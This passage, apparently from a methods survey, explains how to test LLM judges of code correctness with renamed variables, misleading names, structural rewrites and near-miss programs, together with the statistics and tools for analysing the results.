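The proof goes through the model step by step. Renaming the variables only changes the order of the streams. Each stream goes through the same calculation whatever its place in the order, and an average doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. The replacement step and the final scoring still match each stream with its own variable's positions. A judge would output a verdict, which contains no variables, so the renaming would leave it unchanged and the theorem would reduce to M(f(x)) = M(x).

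Işık and Li tested small models on two kinds of logical formulas. In the task below, the model must find true-or-false values that make a formula true. "Biased" again means that the names always first appear in the same order in the training answers. Alpha-covariance is the consistency score introduced earlier, measured here on formulas with five variables.

| Model | Training data | Correct answers | Alpha-covariance |
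|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | ordinary | 95.62% | 76.02% |
| Ordinary transformer | biased | 41.57% | 10.65% |
| Random embeddings | biased | 93.25% | 92.98% |
| Symbol-Invariant Transformer | biased | 98.03% | 100% |
| Symbol-Invariant Transformer | one tenth of the ordinary data | 70.43% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | general text | 99.73% | 1.03% |

The design made the model consistent and accurate on the biased data, where the ordinary transformer failed. With less training data, it was equally consistent but got 30% of the answers wrong, so guaranteed invariance, like canonicalization, is little evidence of understanding.

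GPT-5.2 shows the reverse. Its score of 1.03% means it gave about 119 different answers to 120 renamings of the same formula, yet nearly all its answers were correct because most formulas have many solutions. On the second task, which used formulas about events over time, GPT-5.2 got 86.83% right, while the Symbol-Invariant Transformer, trained on the biased data, got 98.24%.

Işık and Li also converted ordinary trained models to the new design, without the combined view. After five more passes through the training data, accuracy was 95.12% on the formulas about time, down from 97.96%, and 90.55% on the other task, down from 95.57%.

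The experiments did not include code. The number of streams grows with the number of variables, and the experiments stopped at ten, while a large program can have hundreds. The model also can't introduce a new variable name in its output, though a judge that only gives a verdict wouldn't need to. Identifying which names in a Python program are safe to rename would still require the same scope analysis that a normalizer needs. Comments and function names would remain visible to the model. The theorem also doesn't cover restructured programs.

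## Combining the tests to sort failures by cause

The result of each test described so far has more than one possible explanation. Running all the tests on the same programs with the same judge rules out many of these explanations, because different causes should change verdicts in different tests.

### The procedure

1. Certify the pairs. An algorithm confirms that the renamed versions are alpha-equivalent to the original, tests check the structural rewrites, and one input with a different result confirms each near-miss.
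2. Judge every unchanged program several times to measure the noise floor.
3. Replace the local names with neutral labels.
4. Replace them with misleading names.
5. Restore the original names and rewrite the structure.
6. Make a near-miss of the original and of each edited version.
7. Normalize all the programs and judge them again, including once with a second set of standard names.

Certification comes first because published edits are often faulty. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a study that found that many publicly shared "semantics-preserving" edits change what the program does. Layout can also change by accident, because a script that edits a syntax tree usually reprints the whole program. *CodeCrash* (2025) put each program into a standard form before editing it, then ran every edited version before showing it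 to a model.

The second step is necessary even at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical inputs at this setting. The judges compared answers to chat prompts, not programs. On one benchmark, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of the comparisons and two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.9%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 13% to 14% for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini at temperature one, with the least stable items mostly in coding, writing and reasoning. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a noise floor measured for one judge or kind of material applies to another.

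Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. If the provider sometimes returns a stored answer to a repeated prompt, the judge will look more consistent than it is. Adding a different meaningless string to each prompt would prevent this, and *Jagged Judges* (2026) includes trials that do so with 64-character strings. The edited versions need repeated runs too. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026), for example, prompted each model ten times for every original bug and ten times for every transformed one.

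Misleading names work best as a test when some make correct code look wrong and others make incorrect code look right. For example, we could name the running total `even_total` or `odd_total` in both the correct `sum_even` and the near-miss that adds the odd numbers.

| Program | Right verdict | Judge that follows `even_total` | Judge that follows `odd_total` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the even numbers | correct | accepts | rejects |
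| Adds the odd numbers | incorrect | accepts | rejects |

If wrong names only confused a judge, it would make mistakes when the name contradicts the code, but its verdicts would not consistently match the name. For example, a judge that accepts any program it can't understand would accept both the correct program with `odd_total` and the near-miss with `even_total`.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, used a similar design to test how models predict a program's output. They wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions. In the first, the code matched its names and comments. In the second, they changed a name or comment to contradict the code, for instance by replacing "even" with "odd", and in the third they changed the code instead. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 or 2024. Accuracy fell by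 an average of 39.7 percentage points when the code conflicted with a name or comment, and up to 49% of a model's answers on the conflicting versions matched the misleading text. The drop would probably be smaller on ordinary code, because the researchers kept only functions where the conflict affected at least one of these models.

### The pattern each cause predicts

In the table, "excess" means that verdicts differ more often than they do between repeats of the same program.

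| Cause | Neutral names | Misleading names | Structural rewrite | Near-misses | Normalized code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run noise only | no excess | no excess | no excess | mostly rejected | no change |
| Needs helpful names to follow the code | excess | similar excess | no excess | harder to spot with neutral names | verdicts on renamed copies agree, but accuracy falls |
| Follows what names say | no excess | large excess, in the direction of the names | no excess | accepted if the names fit the task | verdicts on renamed copies agree, and the judge rejects more near-misses |
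| Can't follow some structures | no excess | no excess | excess | same verdict on the rewrite and its near-miss | flips on rewrites remain |
| Favours a certain length or style | possible excess in one direction | possible excess in the same direction | excess, also on padded programs | same shift as for correct programs | flips remain if lengths still differ |
| Ignores the program | no excess | no excess | no excess | same verdict as correct programs | no change |

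The table treats each cause on its own, but a real judge will probably show a mixture of causes. The near-miss column is needed to distinguish noise alone from ignoring the program, because both would produce the same results in the three columns before it.

Since normalization guarantees agreement between renamed copies, the last step is informative mainly for structural rewrites, near-misses and the second set of names.

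### An invented example

Suppose a judge assesses 200 correct programs, one for each of 200 problems. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Comparison with the original | Verdicts that differ | After subtracting the noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| Same program again | 4% | |
| Neutral names | 7% | 3 points |
| Misleading names | 19% | 15 points |
| Structural rewrite | 12% | 8 points |

Neutral and misleading names both replace the originals, but only misleading names give false information about the program. We therefore estimate the effect of that false information as the difference between the two, 15 − 3 = 12 points. This assumes that losing the original names does equal harm in both cases. If wrong names are also more confusing than empty ones, some of the 12 points are due to confusion, and the test with `even_total` and `odd_total` would help us estimate how many.

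The 3-point difference for neutral names remains ambiguous, because failure to track the variables and a bias against names like `v1` would both produce it. There may also be no effect, since 3 points is six programs out of 200 and the standard error is about 2.3 points if we treat the two rates as independent.

The 8 points for structural rewrites could be due to either structure or length. The padded programs and the near-misses of the rewrites help to separate these two explanations.

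Subtracting the noise floor is itself only approximate. Noise and an edit can both reverse the verdict on the same program, and the two reversals then cancel out. Let n be the noise floor and q the share of programs whose verdict the edit would change if there were no noise. If noise and edit act independently, the observed flip rate is

f = q(1 − n) + n(1 − q)

and therefore

q = (f − n) / (1 − 2n)

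With n = 4%, this gives 3.3, 16.3 and 8.7 points instead of 3, 15 and 8. The correction is small here, but independence is doubtful because most noise comes from a few borderline cases. In Ayyagari's experiment, Gemini's 4.9% came from roughly 12% of the comparisons, where its verdicts differed between about 40% of the pairs of runs.

If our judge accepts a borderline program on 72% of runs, two runs disagree 2 × 0.72 × 0.28 = 40% of the time. If a misleading name makes the judge reject the program every time, the new verdict differs from the original 72% of the time, and subtracting the 40% gives 32 points. If the judge had accepted the original on only 28% of runs, the verdicts would differ 28% of the time. Subtracting the same 40% would then give −12 points, even though the name influenced the judge.

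### Testing whether the differences are real

Each original program and its edited version form a pair, so the analysis should compare verdicts within pairs. McNemar's test counts only the pairs where the verdict changed. If the edit has no systematic effect, changes in the two directions should be equally likely. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses the exact version of the test, which calculates the p-value from the binomial distribution. Abdelsalam and colleagues also used it to compare their matching and conflicting programs.

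Here is how the test might turn out in the invented example. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if both directions were equally likely.

| Edit | Accepted, then rejected | Rejected, then accepted | p-value | Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | 9 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Misleading names | 34 | 4 | 0.0000006 | 0.000002 |
| Structural rewrite | 19 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

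McNemar's test detects flips only when more go in one direction than the other. If misleading names had caused 19 flips each way, the p-value would be 1, although the flip rate would still be 19%. To detect such balanced flips, we can record for each program whether two runs on the original disagree, and whether the original and the renamed version disagree. If renaming has no effect, the run on the renamed version is another repeat, so we can apply McNemar's test to these two records.

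The last column corrects for running several tests. In twenty tests of edits that have no effect, we expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, never letting an adjusted value fall below the one before it. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the correction to every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report. An experiment with four edits, two kinds of program and five judges has 40 tests.

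Several programs for one problem, or several renamings of one program, are not independent evidence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error for paired comparisons that allows for such clusters. In our notation it is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² )

n is the number of programs, d_ic is the change in verdict for program i of problem c, and d̄ is the average change. The formula sums the deviations within each problem before squaring, so changes that occur together count as one large deviation. If ten renamings of each program always flipped together, 2,000 pairs would contain no more information than 200, and the ordinary standard error would be too small by a factor of √10, about 3.2. On a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

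The ordinary McNemar test doesn't account for clusters. An experimenter can test one program per problem or use the clustered standard error. They can also estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole problems at random, with all their programs and runs, as *evalci* does with clusters.

Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty only up to a point. In an example from Miller, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Running each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the model's score by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. No number of runs reduces it by more than two-thirds, and only adding questions reduces the rest. Once a judge has run five times on each program, adding problems is therefore likely to help more than adding runs.

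For experiments with several judges, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) combines pairing and clustering in a single statistical model that gives each problem its own level of difficulty.

Correct and incorrect programs need separate results because a shift towards rejection is an error on correct programs but an improvement on incorrect ones. Overall accuracy can therefore stay the same while many verdicts change. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of hardware descriptions, avoids this problem by reporting both overall accuracy and how many right answers become wrong. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) also separates changed verdicts by direction, and compares each judge with its own verdict on the unedited text. This comparison removes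 the effect of differences between judges, but a single verdict on the original can't remove run-to-run noise.

### Tools that automate parts of the procedure

In 2026, researchers released three tools for testing judges. No published experiment has used them on judges of program correctness, but all three use steps that would work for code.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, released in March, with a fixed list of tests. To generate the cases, a language model rewrites each item to flip its correct label, changes its layout, paraphrases it, or makes it longer or shorter. A second model checks whether the rewrites have the intended labels, and a person can then accept, edit or reject them. The tool also submits unchanged copies to measure noise.

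They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on about ten items per test, and no judge was reliable on every benchmark. They conclude that changes in layout cause larger drops than changes in meaning or wording. The table compares those results with the ones for unchanged copies. Each figure is the percentage of scores that matched the expected score, averaged over the four judges. We also averaged the results of the three layout tests.

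| Test | Essay grading | Harmful content | Security misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copies | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Changed layout | 42.5 | 55.6 | 78.3 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |

On the essays, the judges did slightly better with changed layouts than with unchanged copies, so layout can't explain the low scores there. On harmful content they did about 13 points worse, which may be a real effect but could be chance with so few items. Without the first row, the essay results would look like strong evidence that judges are sensitive to layout.

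*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, August 2026) applies mutation testing to judges of class diagrams, which show the main concepts in a piece of software and how they relate. The judge lists ways a diagram fails to match a written description. The tool creates near-misses with eleven kinds of edit. Five follow fixed rules, such as removing a class, and for the other six a language model writes a plausible but unwanted addition.

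The judge passes only if one of the problems it reports is similar enough in meaning to a description of the planted defect, as measured by a small language model. This check had a precision of 86% and a recall of 95% on 209 results that the researchers had labelled by hand. They also inspected 79 difficult mutants and found 69 clearly worse than the original and 10 borderline.

Across 547 mutants and six combinations of model and prompt, the judges found 82.4% of the defects. They detected 96% to 98% of additions from an unrelated domain, but only 62% to 73% of missing classes, attributes and relationships. To check for false alarms, annotators reviewed the problems the judges reported in ten unedited diagrams.

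| Judge | Planted defects found | Reported problems that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.4% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |

GPT-5-mini found almost as many defects as GPT-5.3-Codex, but nearly two-thirds of the defects it reported in the unedited diagrams were invalid. A judge can evidently do well on near-misses by reporting many defects, so the procedure also needs correct programs. Requiring the judge to identify the planted defect would also be useful for code, because a judge that rejects a near-miss for the wrong reason hasn't understood the program.

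*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, October 2026) replaces the fixed list of tests with an AI agent. The agent reads the judge's instructions, its implementation and some example inputs, works out which abilities the judge needs, and designs edits, specifying how each should affect the score. For a toxicity judge, it added belittling remarks without swear words and required that the toxicity score not fall. This approach would suit judges of code, since renaming `total` to `v1` should leave a correctness verdict unchanged but lower a readability score.

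To validate each edit, three runs of GPT-5.2 voted on whether the planned edit fits the judge's purpose, whether the generated text makes that edit, and whether the expected effect applies to that text. The researchers sampled ten cases per edit and kept the edit as a test family if at least six passed. For judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity, SANE produced 77 valid families, compared with 21 from the Judge Reliability Harness. The researchers found at least one fault in 31 of the SANE families and 10 of the Judge Reliability Harness families.

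Some of these faults may be noise, because the main experiment ran each judge once per input and a single violation was enough to mark a family. If noise alone caused violations in 4% of cases, a family of ten cases would have a 34% chance of at least one violation. SANE's tests can allow small changes in score, which should lower that risk.

Better evidence for SANE comes from a comparison of eleven judge models on faithfulness. Their ranking by SANE's pass rates had a rank correlation of 0.85 with a ranking based on human labels, compared with 0.10 for the Judge Reliability Harness. But all the validation votes came from a language model, and people did not check the generated cases.

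### Are the two causes separable inside a model?

The strongest objection to the procedure is that a model may not work out a program's behaviour separately from its names. The name `total`, for example, may lead it to interpret a loop as a running sum. The name is then part of how the model interprets the program, so a flip has no single cause. Le and colleagues offer some support for this view, because they expected output prediction to depend mainly on the code but found that removing the names made predictions worse.

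Work on model internals provides evidence for both explanations. Abdelsalam and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on two versions of a function that differed in one place, copied part of its internal state from one run into the other, and measured how far its preferred answer shifted. Copying the state at the changed word in an early layer, or at the last word in a late layer, reproduced almost all of the difference in preference between the two runs. The method practically guarantees both results, because an early copy is nearly the same as changing the word itself, and the model computes its answer from the state at the last word.

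The middle layers are more informative, because a few other words there each carried about half of the difference. In one example with Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers changed "even" to "odd" in the text around the code, and part of the effect appeared at the `0` in the condition, although the condition was the same in both versions. This suggests the model had combined the misleading word with its reading of the code. But patching only shows where a difference is present, so it can't establish how the model uses that difference.

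Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* that models also represent a variable's behaviour independently of its name. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal state what role a variable plays, such as accumulating values or holding the largest value so far. Across five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, giving the variable a neutral name lowered the probes' score for telling roles apart by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to about 88, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

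However, all the other names and comments stayed in place, so the probes may have relied on them. When the researchers edited the code so that the variable no longer played its role, the probes usually gave the edited version a lower score, but they still classified about 70% of the edited variables as having the role. Finding a role in the model's internal state also doesn't show that the model uses it. The researchers altered the states associated with particular roles while a model was writing code. This often changed the roles in the resulting program but made the code less likely to be correct, and it was not clearly better than random alterations at changing roles in programs that still passed the tests.

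A model can in principle learn to track variables by following assignments. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) trained a transformer on artificial programs until it could follow long chains of assignments and ignore irrelevant ones. This result doesn't show how often a large model does the same in ordinary code, where names are usually a reliable shortcut.

The procedure estimates how verdicts respond to edits, which doesn't require the causes to be separate inside the model. In the invented example, misleading names changed about 12 more verdicts per hundred than neutral names did. A developer who hides the local names before judging can expect to avoid roughly that many flips, whatever happens inside the model. In discussing Face/Off in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen and colleagues sketch how changed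 names might lead to changed answers but likewise don't claim to have identified the mechanism.

The objection does mean that we can't treat 12, 3 and 8 points as shares of a total, because the same program may flip in more than one test and a flip may need two causes at once. We can test for this by combining edits, for example by giving the structural rewrites neutral names. If the two edits acted separately and rarely affected the same programs, we would expect an excess of about 3 + 8 = 11 points. If the excess were 20 points, many programs would flip only when the judge faced an unfamiliar structure without helpful names, and we couldn't assign those flips to either edit alone.
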